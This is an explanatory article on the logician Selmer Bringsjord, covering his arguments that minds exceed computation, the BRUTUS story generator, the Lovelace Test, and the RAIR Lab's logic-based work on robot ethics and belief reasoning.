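# Selmer Bringsjord: his career, the RAIR Lab and his views on machine minds

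## Education, doctoral thesis and first books, to 1997

Selmer Bringsjord (born November 24, 1958) is an American logician, philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a technical university in Troy, New York. He directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab, which builds AI systems based on formal logic. Unusually, he builds reasoning machines while also arguing that no such machine can ever equal a human mind. According to ExpertFile's *Selmer Bringsjord*, a profile written for journalists, he believes he has established this limit by deduction alone, so no engineering success would count against it.

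### Education and the move to Rensselaer

In an interview for Mind Matters News, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord traced his attachment to logic, the mind and computation to his last year of high school. He earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania and then went to Brown University, where he attended his first AI class in the early 1980s. He completed his doctorate in philosophy there in 1987. The *Selmer Bringsjord* entry in Academic Tree, a database of who taught whom, lists his thesis as "The Failure of Computationalism" and his adviser as Roderick Chisholm.

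Chisholm was among the most influential American philosophers of knowledge in the second half of the twentieth century, and also wrote at length on what a person is. He held that people know some of their own states especially securely, such as seeming to see something red. Bringsjord's best-documented early argument against machine persons depends on states of this sort. This resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that Chisholm influenced his student.

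Bringsjord joined Rensselaer in 1987 and has taught there since. The author's note to his *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, an essay on computer games from around 2000, lists him in the computer science department and in a combined department of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It also lists a Lilly Fellowship in 1989 and a share in the Hesburgh Award, which a Rensselaer team won in 1995 for interactive, technology-based undergraduate teaching. He later added an appointment in the Lally School of Management.

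He also chaired the cognitive science department for some years. He held the post in October 2010, when WAMC aired *Dr. Selmer Bringsjord, RPI*, and still held it in April 2013, according to SUNY Poly's *RPI's Selmer Bringsjörd delivers April President's Lecture* (2013). His teaching has stayed close to logic. His homepage, *Selmer Bringsjord*, lists courses on logic-based AI for fall 2025 and introductory formal logic for spring 2026. He has also taught the intellectual history of New York City and the Hudson Valley.

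### Turing machines, computationalism and logicist AI

Readers need some theory to understand the thesis's title. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that models what people do when they follow a fixed procedure with pencil and paper. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The machine would be too slow to be practical, but with enough tape and time it can compute anything a laptop can.

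An algorithm is the informal counterpart of a Turing machine. In *How minds can be computational systems*, Rapaport (1998) defines it as a procedure for solving a problem in which every step is clear to whoever executes it, and which eventually stops with a correct answer. He used this definition with beginning students at the State University of New York at Buffalo. Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that algorithms and Turing machines can compute exactly the same things.

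Some well-defined problems have no algorithm. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. If a program H could always decide this correctly, a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D is written to loop forever if H outputs yes and to stop if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, H's output is therefore wrong in both cases. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

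This matters for the philosophy of mind because of computationalism, the thesis that the human mind is, or is equivalent to, a running computer program. If computationalism is true, people have the same limits as Turing machines. Bringsjord would later argue that human minds exceed those limits through what he calls hypercomputation. Rapaport, who defends computationalism, prefers a more cautious version, that cognition is *computable*. He means that some algorithm would produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and he leaves open whether human brains run one. He compares this to the solar system. An astronomer can compute the planets' motions from Kepler's laws, but it doesn't follow that the planets are computing anything. The difference matters for Bringsjord because a proof that people are not Turing machines would refute the stronger thesis but might not refute Rapaport's.

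Bringsjord practises logicist AI, which builds intelligent systems from statements in a formal logic and explicit rules of inference. In his essay on computer games, he borrows an example from a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent searches for gold in a grid of squares that also contains a monster, the wumpus, whose stench reaches the squares directly beside it. Each square is named by its column and row. The agent smells nothing in (1,1) or (2,1), then smells a stench in (1,2), so the wumpus must be in a neighbouring square, (1,1), (2,2) or (1,3). It cannot be in (1,1), because the agent survived there, or in (2,2), because the agent would have smelled it from (2,1). The agent concludes that the wumpus is in (1,3) and adds that sentence to its knowledge base, the formulas that represent what it knows.

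Every step in this reasoning is a formula that a person can read and check, which is much of its appeal to a logician. Bringsjord's students built physical robots that win the game, using a figurine with a doctored picture of his face as the wumpus. He readily granted that such techniques could produce characters with the abilities of an animal, but he did not grant the same for persons.

### *What Robots Can and Can't Be*

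Bringsjord's first book was a novel, *Soft Wars*, which Penguin published in 1991. He set out his philosophical case in *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1992), a volume of nearly 400 pages in the series Studies in Cognitive Systems.

*Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* (Bringsjord, 1994) states the book's two-part thesis. The first part is that AI will keep producing machines that pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden human and has to tell which is which. The second is that the "Person Building Project", the attempt to build a machine that is a person, will inevitably fail. Bringsjord therefore expected machines that act like people in every way a judge could check but are not people.

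According to the publisher's description, reprinted on ValoreBooks' page for *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, Bringsjord supports the optimistic side with a detective story in which Sherlock Holmes and Dr. Watson work on the case of "Silver Blaze". He seems to have become less confident about this side later. By the time of the computer-games essay, he granted only "for the sake of argument" that AI would match human language, and remarked that the machines of the day could not talk as well as a toddler.

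The book supports its pessimistic side by arguing against the proposition that persons are automata. Its arguments draw on free will, the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, introspection and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that his written replies satisfy Chinese speakers outside the room. The man understands nothing of what he writes, and Searle concludes that a computer understands nothing either, because it too only manipulates symbols by rule.

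The argument from introspection is more Bringsjord's own, and Rapaport sets it out in enough detail to follow. It runs roughly like this:

1. People cannot be wrong about how things seem to them. Necessarily, if someone believes that she seems to be in pain, then she does seem to be in pain. Bringsjord calls this "hyper-weak incorrigibilism". It is very weak because it covers only seemings: she may well be wrong about whether her tooth is damaged.
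2. If logicist AI succeeds in building persons, its robots will have every significant mental property that persons have, including this one. Write *r* for such a robot, *F* for "seems to be in pain", *B* for "believes that" and □ for "necessarily". Then □(*B*(*Fr*) → *Fr*).
3. For a logicist robot, believing something consists in having a formula for it in the knowledge base, *K*. So □("*Fr*" is in *K* → *Fr*).
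4. The robot is a physical object, and hardware fails. A fault could put the formula "*Fr*" into *K* at a moment when the robot does not seem to be in pain at all.
5. That possibility contradicts the necessity claimed in step 3. Hence no robot built on these lines has the property, and logicist AI will not produce a person.

Because the thesis about persons is a claim of necessity, a single possible malfunction is enough to show that the robot isn't a person, even if the malfunction is rare or never happens. The target is striking because it is the kind of AI Bringsjord works on. As it stands, the argument doesn't apply to neural networks, which learn numerical weights from data and need not store any formula that could count as a belief.

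### Rapaport's objections

Rapaport's reply grew out of a symposium in Nashville in April 1996, where he and Bringsjord both spoke. He first proposes that for a robot to *seem* to be in pain means that it believes it is in pain. On that reading, the thesis in step 1 is only that anyone who believes that she believes she is in pain does believe she is in pain. If a robot's knowledge base doesn't distinguish believing something from believing that one believes it, the thesis is trivially true of every robot.

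Bringsjord's counterexample was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them and firmly believes that they are equal. So how things seem to a person can differ from what the person believes. Rapaport accepts this for the lengths of lines but denies it for inner states such as pain. That distinction is defensible, but he asserts it more than he argues for it.

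He also thinks step 3's account of belief is too crude. His research group at Buffalo had built a program called Cassie that can represent a belief in two ways, by marking a proposition as accepted or by storing a further proposition that Cassie believes it. Suppose a fault makes Cassie believe that she believes she is in pain, while she also accepts that she is not in pain. A built-in rule would then make her accept that she is in pain, the program would detect the inconsistency, and Cassie would have to give up one of the two beliefs. Either way, her beliefs about herself would again match her state.

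This is ingenious, but it probably doesn't answer the argument. Bringsjord's premise is that persons *cannot* be wrong about how things seem to them, and a mechanism that corrects errors is itself hardware that a second fault could disable.

Rapaport raises a simpler difficulty almost in passing, and it looks like the most damaging one. If a faulty circuit could give a robot a false belief about how things seem to it, he asks, why couldn't a faulty neuron do the same to a person? Anyone who accepts that this could happen must give up the claim that people are infallible about how things seem to them, and then robots lack nothing that people have in this respect. To keep the claim, Bringsjord needs a reason to think that human belief does not depend on the state of the brain in the way robot belief depends on the state of a memory chip. Such a reason would already be most of an argument against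 computationalism, so the introspection argument would add little.

Finally, Rapaport argues that the outcome may not matter much in practice. He expects people to treat machines that pass the Turing Test as persons, morally and perhaps legally, and thinks the concept of a person will expand to include them, as the law has already expanded it to include corporations. Bringsjord could accept this forecast and still deny that the machines are persons, since his claim is about what they are, not how people will treat them.

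The philosopher Larry Hauser joined the debate with a 1997 review of the book in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Bringsjord answered him, and Hauser replied in *Ordinary Devices* (2000). Bringsjord's dispute with Rapaport continued into the next century. According to the editor's introduction to a 2018 issue of the American Philosophical Association's newsletter *Philosophy and Computers*, Bringsjord argues against Rapaport that computer science is properly a part of mathematical logic, and that the Chinese Room shows why meaning can't be reduced to symbol manipulation.

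### *Abortion: A Dialogue* and the marks of a person

Rapaport complained that Bringsjord denied machines could be persons without defining "person". By then Bringsjord was approaching the question another way. In 1997 Hackett published his *Abortion: A Dialogue*, on a dispute that depends largely on what counts as a person and when a human being becomes one. In the computer-games essay, Bringsjord cites an account of personhood he had published that same year and picks out five marks of a person from it: the ability to communicate in a language, autonomy or free will, creativity, phenomenal consciousness (there being something it feels like to be the creature), and robust abstract reasoning, such as the ability to invent a new conceptual scheme and switch to it from an old one.

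Critics can test the list, though it falls short of a definition. It also shifts the argument away from infallible introspection, which is not among the five marks and which people may not have. Language was the only mark he was willing to grant machines. On free will and creativity, he objected that artificial agents "don't seem to originate anything", because they do what their designers built them to do. He was more tentative about abstract reasoning, saying only that some of it may be beyond computation.

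## Machine creativity and the claim that minds exceed computers, 1998 to 2006

Creativity was one of Bringsjord's five marks of a person, and he spent much of the 1990s building a machine that would appear to have it. He and his main partner, David Ferrucci, built BRUTUS, a program that wrote very short stories about betrayal. Ferrucci earned a doctorate in computer science at Rensselaer in 1994 and then worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center. He later led the IBM team that built Watson, the question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

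Bringsjord introduced the storytelling program BRUTUS to a wide readership in *Chess is Too Easy* (1998), an article for MIT Technology Review. By then he had spent seven years and about $750,000 on machine storytelling, with support from the Luce Foundation, Apple, IBM, Rensselaer and the National Science Foundation. He thought chess was a poor test of mind because a machine could in principle play it perfectly by mindlessly searching through the consequences of every move. He proposed a "story game" instead, in which a machine and a master storyteller receive the same opening sentence, each writes fewer than 500 words, and a judge tries to tell which story is the machine's. BRUTUS could not play this game because its knowledge was limited to subjects such as professors, students and dissertations. It could not have continued a story that opened with a man waking up with a tentacle for an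 arm.

### How BRUTUS wrote a story

Bringsjord and Ferrucci started from a logical definition of betrayal. The victim has a goal that the betrayer promises to support, and the victim believes him. But the promise is a lie, part of a plan that also includes an action to thwart the goal. They expressed this definition in FLEX, a logic-programming system based on the language Prolog. In *EP 7.3*, a study of how the program works, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) found that the version they actually ran, BRUTUS1, used a simpler list of slots for a betrayer, a victim, their goals, a lie, a place and an evil action.

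A story came out in four stages:

1. **Theme.** The program searches its stored data for two characters who already fit the slots. The authors had entered a student, Dave Striver, who wants to graduate, and a Professor Hart, whose plan consists of a lie and a refusal to sign Dave's thesis.
2. **Plot.** The program carries out the characters' plans. A general rule has committee members sign when the chairman asks them to, but Hart's plan has him refuse, and Dave fails.
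3. **Structure.** A "story grammar", a set of rewriting rules, expands the story into a setting, goals and plans, the evil action and the victim's state. Further rules expand these into types of sentence.
4. **Prose.** Other hand-written grammars turn each type of sentence into English, with literary touches such as the "ivy-covered clocktowers" of Dave's university.

The simplified grammar in Bringsjord and Ferrucci's book produces a one-paragraph story. Dave loves the University of Rome and wants to graduate. Hart promises to sign his thesis but intends to thwart him, and refuses at the defence. The last sentence is "Dave was crushed." A longer version, "Betrayal in Self-Deception", is much better. It ends with Hart alone in his office, sad about Dave's failure and wondering how to help him, so the reader realises that Hart has deceived himself too.

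Many readers could not tell that a computer had written the longer stories. When a website asked visitors to pick out the computer's story from a set of five, only 25 percent of the 2,000 voters chose correctly, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Brown Alumni Magazine reported in 2007 that another story had fooled a British book agent in an informal experiment by the *Sunday Times*.

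Wardrip-Fruin was much less impressed once he had looked at the code. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had fixed the characters, their plans, the events and almost all of the sentence order before the program ran, so it could hardly vary the result. He also noticed that the one part the program didn't need was its definition of betrayal, which they were proudest of. The definition only matched characters they had already built to betray and be betrayed, and a random choice would have worked as well. He compared the project to "a literary hoax", though he suspected that they had fooled themselves too. That is harsh, but the published code supports his criticism of BRUTUS1. The website contest mostly measured how well two people could write a story and cut it into reusable pieces.

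### Bringsjord's verdict on his own program

Bringsjord also concluded that BRUTUS contributed little, and he regarded it as evidence of the limits of machines. He told Brown Alumni Magazine that the program "doesn't have the ability to read and learn", and he thought that AI enthusiasts "lose sight of how little machines do and how much people do".

He and Ferrucci took the same position in *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* (2000), their book on BRUTUS. They wrote that they "cheerfully operate under the belief that human (literary) creativity is beyond computation" and aimed to engineer only its appearance. They still expected BRUTUS's design to lead eventually to a storyteller that could compete with inspired authors. Bringsjord was more pessimistic in the 1998 article, predicting that computers would never beat human storytellers, even in stories of 500 words. He argued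 that writing a compelling story requires feeling what it is like to be the characters, and that no machine feels anything.

Today's language models can write a 500-word story from any opening sentence, so anyone can now run Bringsjord's contest. If a competent judge preferred a machine's story to a master writer's, Bringsjord would have to give up either his claim that good fiction needs a conscious author or his claim that machines are never conscious. He would presumably give up the claim about fiction.

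Ronald de Sousa (2000), reviewing *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, admired the program but found the philosophy unconvincing. One of the book's arguments is that no machine is creative, because creating requires producing something new and machines only run algorithms, which produce nothing new. De Sousa replied that by this reasoning no ordinary mathematical proof could be creative either. He then argued that Turing machines can be creative, because humans are creative, human brains are neural networks, and neural networks are equivalent to Turing machines. Bringsjord would deny that a person's thinking is only the activity of such a network. But then the argument about creativity depends on computationalism being false, so it cannot be used as evidence against computationalism.

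### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord's complaint that machines originate nothing goes back to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), turned her remark into a test. They objected that the Turing Test rewards trickery, because the builders of programs that do well on it know perfectly well that they have only fooled the judges. Their own test concerns a machine *A*, its output *o* and its human designer *H*. The machine passes if and only if:

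1. *A* produces *o*.
2. *o* is not the result of a hardware fluke, and *A* could repeat the process that led to it.
3. *H*, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *A* produced *o*.

BRUTUS clearly fails the third condition, since its designers published an explanation as long as a book.

The Lovelace Test is harder to apply to modern neural networks. Their developers write the training procedure, but nobody chooses the individual weights, which often number in the billions. Developers often cannot explain why a network gave one answer rather than another, so these networks might seem to pass the test routinely.

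Bringsjord told WNYC, in *The Computer As Artist*, that the designer of a creative machine, "knowing the algorithms involved", must be "completely mystified" by its output. Stephen Thaler, who invented a neural network called the Creativity Machine, said that his system had already met this requirement, but Bringsjord was not persuaded. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* explains that surprise is not enough to pass Bringsjord's test, because programs often surprise their programmers. The programmer, or another expert, must still be unable to explain the result when looking back at it.

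This reply works against mere surprise, but it leaves open what counts as an explanation. Anyone with the weights and enough patience can trace a network's output one multiplication at a time, and the same is true of every other program that runs on an ordinary computer. If tracing the calculation counts as explaining the output, no such program could ever pass, and the test would only restate Lovelace's opinion. If an explanation must instead make the output intelligible, by giving reasons why the network produced this sentence or image, many networks pass, but with dull outputs as well as good ones. For example, a network that mistakes a muffin for a dog may baffle its developers, but nobody would call the mistake creative.

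On the looser reading, whether a machine passes the Lovelace Test also depends on how much people know. If researchers worked out next year how a network had composed a melody, the machine would lose its creativity without having changed. De Sousa was willing to accept something like this. He suggested that what people call creativity may be just "the right kind of ignorance" in the face of complexity, in which case BRUTUS fell short only because its authors had explained it so well. Bringsjord cannot accept that, because for him creativity is a real power that persons have and machines lack. So opacity shouldn't count as creativity, and the test needs a further condition on the quality or novelty of the output.

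### *Superminds* and the modal argument

If people originate things and computers don't, something about the mind must go beyond computation. Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen, a philosopher at Rensselaer, argue for that conclusion in *Superminds: People Harness Hypercomputation, and More* (2003). They claim that people process information as Turing machines do, but also hypercompute, which means processing information in ways no Turing machine can. They also claim that people have properties, such as conscious experience, that neither Turing machines nor hypercomputers could have.

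A well-known argument that minds exceed computers starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence the system cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, argued that mathematicians can see that this sentence is true, so no formal system captures what they can do. The usual objection is that they can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and they may not know that about a system complex enough to describe their own reasoning. Bringsjord sides with the critics, and in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), he and Arkoudas state flatly that all such arguments fail.

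Their replacement uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. A reviewer's summary in the MaRDI portal's entry for *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), a mathematics database, gives the core of it. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem. This is a theorem, so it holds in every possible situation.
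2. A person could possibly solve it. Imagine someone who runs a program by hand, taking half a minute over the first step, a quarter of a minute over the next, then an eighth, and so on. After one minute she has finished infinitely many steps and knows whether the program ever stops.
3. If a person is a Turing machine, she is one essentially, meaning in every possible situation in which she exists.
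4. So if a person were a Turing machine, she could not possibly solve the halting problem. That contradicts step 2, and therefore persons are not Turing machines.
5. Persons do process information, and if they do not do it as Turing machines, they do it as hypercomputers. Therefore human minds hypercompute.

Critics mostly reject the possibility claim in step 2. The reviewer writes that a person could certainly find the argument "less than convincing". In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Müller (2011) concludes that nothing in the actual world could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. But Bringsjord and Arkoudas claim only that it is *mathematically* possible for a mind to hypercompute. Mathematicians have described hypercomputers consistently and in detail, and a physical limit does not make those descriptions contradictory. Müller's conclusion therefore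 doesn't refute step 2, but if he is right, it is hard to see how an actual brain could hypercompute.

So weak a notion of possibility supports computationalism just as well. A computationalist can start from the claim that a person is *possibly* a Turing machine. According to step 3, anything that is a Turing machine in one possible situation is one in all of them, including the actual one, so the person is a Turing machine. In symbols, with *Mp* for "this person is a Turing machine" and ◇ for "possibly", ◇*Mp* and □(*Mp* → □*Mp*) together imply *Mp* in S5, a standard modal logic that Bringsjord uses elsewhere. At most one of the two arguments' starting claims can be true, and imagining a very fast worker doesn't settle which.

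A similar problem is that anyone can imagine a laptop that doubles its speed at every step, yet nobody concludes that laptops are hypercomputers. Bringsjord could answer that such a laptop would no longer be working as a Turing machine, but a computationalist can say the same about the person in step 2, which amounts to rejecting step 3. The final step is also loose, because persons could fail to be Turing machines without anyone ever having hypercomputed.

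Bringsjord has not changed his position, and in 2026 he still recommends the paper on his homepage as a "key warmup" for a forthcoming work on whether AI will match human intelligence. Rapaport, who takes the opposite side, says in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that no argument that cognition is uncomputable has won general acceptance.

### The busy beaver argument

In 2006 Bringsjord and seven co-authors tried again with a different uncomputable problem. The busy beaver function, Σ(*n*), gives the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with *n* states can print on a blank tape before it stops. No single program can compute Σ(*n*) for every *n*. They took up Gödel's remark that the human mind has a power "converging to infinity", and argued that if people can work out Σ(*n*), they can eventually work out Σ(*n*+1). By induction, they argued, people can reach every value, which no Turing machine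 can do. The abstract of *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* calls the argument "formidable, not conclusive".

The argument depends entirely on the step from *n* to *n*+1, which is doubtful. An online collaboration established the value for five states, 4,098, only in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. Researchers have also designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the value of Σ for that number of states, and people would need new axioms and some reason to trust them. Even if people could keep finding values without limit, that would not show that minds exceed Turing machines. For each *n*, there is a trivial program that prints the right number. No Turing machine can do so for every *n*, but a long series of separate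 human discoveries isn't a single method that works for every *n* either.

### The argument that P = NP

Bringsjord also applied modal proof to the most famous open question in computer science at the time, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe that the two differ, but *P=NP* (Bringsjord and Taylor 2004) argues that they are the same. Finding the shortest network that connects *n* points is so hard that a quick method for it would give a quick method for everything in NP. When pins are placed between two glass plates and dipped in soapy water, the film seems to find the shortest network at once. Bringsjord and Taylor add the premise of digital physics, that the universe is a computer,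 and infer that some Turing machine could do what the film does just as quickly. For *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson bought glass plates and tried it. With three or four pegs the film usually found the shortest network, but with more it often settled on a worse one. When Bringsjord published a revised version in 2017, he dismissed such experiments as a waste of time, because his proof requires the process to work only in some remote possible world. That answers Aaronson but makes the premises much harder to assess. Arkoudas published a commentary in the same journal issue, and *Tolerating the Barcan Formula, and Refining Digital Physics* (Bringsjord 2017) responds to him on digital physics and on the Barcan formula, a disputed principle of modal logic. The formula says that if there could be something of a certain kind, then something already exists that could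 be of that kind. The proof seems to need a principle like this, since it moves from a machine that could exist to one that does.

### *Mental Metalogic*

Wikipedia credits Bringsjord with one more book from these years, *Mental Metalogic: A New, Unifying Theory of Human and Machine Reasoning*, written with the psychologist Yingrui Yang and dated 2007. It probably never appeared. The RAIR Lab's publication list (2022) doesn't include it under that year, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits *Superminds*. Yang and Bringsjord did present the theory in papers from the early 2000s. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether people reason by applying formal rules to sentences or by picturing the situations the sentences describe. Yang and Bringsjord proposed that people do both and switch between them, sometimes within a single problem.

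## The RAIR Lab: people, money and research, from the early 2000s

While Bringsjord was arguing that no machine could equal a human mind, he was also setting up the RAIR Lab to build more capable machines. Its exact starting date is unclear. Rensselaer (RPI) describes the lab only as "going strong for over two decades". It had opened by 2003, because its name appears on a paper from that year, which is also the first year in the lab's *Publication List*.

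The lab's projects range from a robot that solves block puzzles to software that checks proofs in relativity theory. The lab describes their methods as "invariably based on reasoning". In practice this has mostly meant logicist AI.

### Members and collaborators

In 2026 the RAIR Lab's *Current Members* page lists five people: Bringsjord, the assistant director Bram van Heuveln, the doctoral students Brandon Rozek and James Oswald, and Daniel Obolensky, who helps direct robotics research. Much of the lab's best-known work came from four earlier collaborators.

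Paul Bello received his doctorate in 2005. He worked with Bringsjord on software for teaching people to reason, and then on robot ethics. He now heads a section at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Konstantine Arkoudas, who co-wrote the modal argument for hypercomputing minds, invented NDL, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He and Bringsjord also wrote the lab's first cognitive calculus.

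Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who finished his doctorate in 2013 and later joined Meta, became Bringsjord's most frequent co-author. He built much of the lab's theorem-proving software. He and Bringsjord also wrote the entry on artificial intelligence in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2018), which has probably reached more readers than any of their technical papers.

John Licato earned his doctorate in 2015 and later joined the University of South Florida. His CV on VisualCV credits him and Bringsjord with the term "analogico-deductive reasoning", in which a system uses an analogy to suggest a hypothesis and then tries to prove it. In 2013 they and three colleagues used the method to get from the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

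### Funding

RPI credits Bringsjord with more than $27 million in awards as principal or co-principal investigator. A 2024 speaker's biography, Global Outlook's *Selmer Bringsfjord*, gives a total of over $28 million. Co-investigators at several universities often share a grant, so these totals overstate what the lab received.

ExpertFile's list of sponsors includes the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Luce and Templeton foundations, AT&T, IBM and Apple. The rest are mostly military or intelligence agencies: the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL) and its office of scientific research (AFOSR), the defence research agency DARPA, and IARPA, its counterpart for intelligence.

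Several projects besides the storytelling work of the 1990s have known sponsors. The NSF funded work on social robotics under award 0722277. The Educational Testing Service, which sets American admissions tests, sponsored the work that led to psychometric AI. AFRL supported the 2006 method for robot ethics, and ONR paid for the later work on double effect.

ONR also funded a larger project on moral reasoning in robots, announced in 2014, which brought together Rensselaer, Tufts, Brown and the US Navy. According to RPI's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong*, Matthias Scheutz of Tufts led the project, and Bringsjord's lab was to supply the formal models of moral reasoning. Paul Bello, a graduate of the lab, was the ONR officer in charge of the programme and so oversaw a grant that helped fund the lab.

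### Psychometric AI

The Turing Test is a poor guide for engineers because it covers every topic at once. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed a more practical goal, psychometric AI, which aims to build machines that do at least solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. They meant this broadly and included a test that asks people to think of unusual uses for tin cans.

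Bettina Schimanski, who earned her doctorate under Bringsjord in 2006, worked with him on PERI, a robot with a camera, a mechanical arm and a two-fingered gripper. It could do "Block Design", a part of the Wechsler adult intelligence test in which people arrange coloured blocks to match a picture. The program divided the picture into pieces and checked whether each piece matched a side of an available block. If not, it divided the picture again. Once every piece matched, the arm put the blocks in place. In seconds, PERI also solved a harder commercial puzzle that might take a clever person half an hour.

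This was neat engineering but weak evidence of intelligence. Psychologists care about a person's score on Block Design because people who do well on it tend to do well on other mental tasks. A program written for block puzzles can get a perfect score and still be useless at everything else. Bringsjord and Schimanski knew this, and wanted PERI eventually to handle tests it had never seen. General-purpose language models have since come much closer to that on written tests, but by learning from huge amounts of text rather than by formal proof.

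Bringsjord and Schimanski placed psychometric AI within "weak" AI, which covers how a machine behaves and not whether it is conscious. Even complete success in psychometric AI would therefore not have changed Bringsjord's view of machine minds.

### Proving that an action is permissible

A machine that passes tests may still behave badly. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The method works like this:

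1. People choose an ethical code. It can be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture, and the method takes no side.
2. Logicians translate the code into formulas. They add formulas for general facts about time and action, and for local facts such as a hospital's floor plan.
3. Before each significant action, the software looks for a proof that the action is permissible.
4. If the software cannot settle the question, the robot stops and waits for human overseers, who can work through the problem with their own proof software.

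The main argument for this approach is that a proof justifies more trust than testing does. A robot that has behaved well in a thousand trials may still fail in the next one, whereas a proof covers every case its premises describe. But a valid proof can still lead to the wrong action if its premises are false. For example, a hospital robot that mistakes one patient for another may validly prove that it should give a drug that is wrong for the patient in front of it.

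Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. The first could switch off a patient's life support so that her organs could save five other people. The second could delay another patient's expensive painkiller to save money. The researchers wrote four ethical codes and asked which guaranteed the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm. Only one did, which isn't surprising, because it stated that the first robot ought to keep the life support on and included a second code under which the other robot ought not to delay the painkiller. If the robots are assumed to do what they ought to do, the good outcome follows in a few steps. So the example shows that software can work out what an ethical code implies, but people made the hard ethical choices when they wrote the code.

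Bringsjord and colleagues were frank about the difficulties. One is speed, since rich logics are slow to reason in. Another is that the method is useless where nobody can state the right ethical principles. The most interesting is a paradox devised by Roderick Chisholm, Bringsjord's doctoral adviser. Write Ought(*p*) for "it ought to be that *p*", *s* for "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that he will". Then suppose:

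1. Ought(*s*). Jones ought to operate.
2. Ought(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient so.
3. ¬*s* → Ought(¬*t*). If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*. He does not operate.

All four could easily be true in a real hospital. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply Ought(*t*) and the last two imply Ought(¬*t*), and these cannot both hold. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a single negligent surgeon could enable a robot that acts on proofs to prove that any action is permissible. The lab's later logics attach each obligation to a particular situation, which blocks this contradiction.

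### Cognitive calculi and the false-belief task

Moral reasoning also depends on what other people think. To recognise a lie, for instance, one must consider what the speaker believes. The lab's tool for this is the cognitive calculus. The RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* page describes how to build one from an ordinary logic, which has a formal language, rules of inference and a semantics that fixes what its formulas mean. The method adds operators for mental verbs such as "knows" and "believes", adds rules of inference for them, and removes the separate semantics. An operator's meaning then comes entirely from the rules for reasoning with it.

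The lab's main example is the deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC. It has operators for perceiving (**P**), knowing (**K**), believing (**B**), desiring (**D**), intending (**I**) and being obliged (**O**), among others. The formula **B**(*a*, *t*, *φ*) means that agent *a* believes at time *t* that *φ*. Since *φ* can itself contain a **B**, the calculus can express beliefs about beliefs.

Arkoudas and Bringsjord demonstrated the approach in 2008 on the false-belief task, a standard test in child psychology. Anne puts a marble in box 1 while Sally watches. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the marble to box 2. The experimenter then asks a child who has seen everything where Sally will look. Children younger than about four or five usually choose box 2, because that is where the marble is. In simplified form, with *s* for Sally and *c* for the child, the correct reasoning goes:

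1. **P**(*s*, *t*₁, in box 1). Sally sees the marble go into box 1.
2. **B**(*s*, *t*₁, in box 1). She therefore believes it is there.
3. **B**(*s*, *t*₃, in box 1). She still believes this when she returns, because things stay where they are unless something moves them, and she saw nothing move the marble.
4. **B**(*c*, *t*₃, **B**(*s*, *t*₃, in box 1)). The child works all this out, and so has a belief about Sally's belief.
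5. Sally wants the marble, so the child predicts that she will look in box 1.

A child who fails the test skips the fourth step and relies on her own belief, **B**(*c*, *t*₃, in box 2). The 2008 system could model both this child and one who passes.

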